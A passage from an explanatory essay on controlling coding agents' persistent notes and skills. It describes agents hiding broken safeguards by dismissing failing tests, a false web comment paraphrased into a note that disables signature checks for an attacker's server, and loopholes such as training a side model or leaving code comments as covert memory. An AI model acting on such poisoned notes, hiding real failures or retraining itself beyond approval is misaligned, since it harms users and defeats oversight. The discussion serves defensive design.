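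A project maintainer reads the procedure and finds no problems. The company then gives it to agents on other projects, and includes some cases where the test is right and the code has a broken safeguard, because a skill for handling unreliable tests could teach agents to dismiss real failures.

Suppose agents with the skill solve 62% of the ordinary tasks, up from 55%, but the share of broken safeguards they hide rises from 3% to 12%. Despite the improvement on ordinary tasks, the skill can't be promoted because 12% exceeds the 5% cap. The maintainer could narrow the skill to tests that sometimes pass and sometimes fail on unchanged code, then evaluate it again.

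Stricter caps take more test runs to verify. If the company wants to be 95% confident that agents with the skill make an unauthorised deletion in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, it needs about 3,000 runs with no such deletion. With 300 such runs, it can only claim a rate below 1%. A small team will rarely have time for 3,000 runs, so it may be better off restricting what the deletion tool can do.

### A false entry

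While fixing an installation error, the agent reads a comment on a public website in which someone claims that the project's maintainers have approved turning off signature checks for one download server. These checks confirm who published a package. The claim is false, and an attacker controls the server.

If the agent copies the comment into a note, the software recognises the source and asks the user to approve it. If the agent instead writes "Signature checks aren't needed for this server" in its own words, the software may treat the note as the agent's own conclusion. Wu and colleagues found a similar problem when agents rewrote harmful entries over several sessions.

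The software could label every note as unverified if the agent read outside text earlier in the session. But coding agents read outside text all the time, so users would have to approve most notes and would soon stop reading them. A reasonable compromise is to require approval only for notes about permissions or security. The software would need a classifier to recognise those notes, and the classifier would sometimes be wrong.

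Suppose the note gets through and no one discovers it for 12 days. If the agent saved it as a permission, it would have expired after a week, but if it was saved as a fact about the project and used every day, it would still be there. Software enforces the expiry rule, but whether it works depends partly on the agent choosing the right category.

The team deletes the note, but some sessions have already installed packages from the attacker's server. The team can use the record of which notes each session loaded to find the sessions it needs to check. It can then remove the packages and replace any access keys the packages could have read. Without that record, the team would have to inspect everything the agent had done in 12 days.

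### A request to retrain

A team leader is tired of correcting the same mistakes and tells the agent, "Fine-tune yourself on our last six months of sessions." A coding agent can run commands, so with the right credentials it might be able to start the training job.

Under the limit, the training service doesn't accept the agent's credentials. The agent can send the release board a proposal that describes the mistakes and the data. The team leader's request doesn't count as approval, because the leader has authority over the project but not over training.

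The board first has to check which developers agreed to let the company train on their sessions. Differential privacy would be of little use here because, with only 30 developers, the noise needed to hide one person's contribution would probably also hide most of what the model could learn from the others. The board could choose an adapter for the company alone, compare it with the released model category by category, and keep the old version ready.

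The rule about fixed weights covers every model the agent uses because a rule covering only the main model would have an obvious loophole. The agent could train a small open model on the same sessions, install it on the company's server and use its output to guide decisions. The main model's digital fingerprint would not change, but the system would still have learned from the sessions.

### What software can't enforce

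Software is good at enforcing rules that don't require it to understand what a note means, such as where data goes, who can read it, when it expires and who can approve a change. The agent's cooperation matters most when following a rule requires interpretation, such as deciding what the user intended or whether today's task resembles last week's.

Suleyman similarly distinguishes containment, which sets and enforces boundaries on a system, from alignment, which gives it good values. NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control* reports his January 2026 remark that alignment without enforceable limits amounts to "asking nicely". By this standard, the rule that a note applies only to the situations it describes is only a request until a tool enforces it, as with deletions.

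Some limits will still be only requests to the agent, however. A rule can confine the agent's notes to one folder, but a coding agent also has to edit the project's files, and nearly any of them can carry a message to a later session. A code comment such as "tests in this folder are unreliable, update them if they fail" works as a memory even though it never enters the memory store. Software can't block such comments without making the agent useless for programming. The company has to rely on the people who review the code, and they may see nothing wrong with the comment.

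A company can at least measure how often its agent follows the rules that software can't enforce. It has to load the notes and watch what the agent does, because reading them isn't enough. In tests by Liang and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 was far less careful with its own notes than Fable 5, so the same written limit could work well with one model and fail with another. The company would need to repeat the measurement whenever it changes the model, even if the wording of the limit stays the same.
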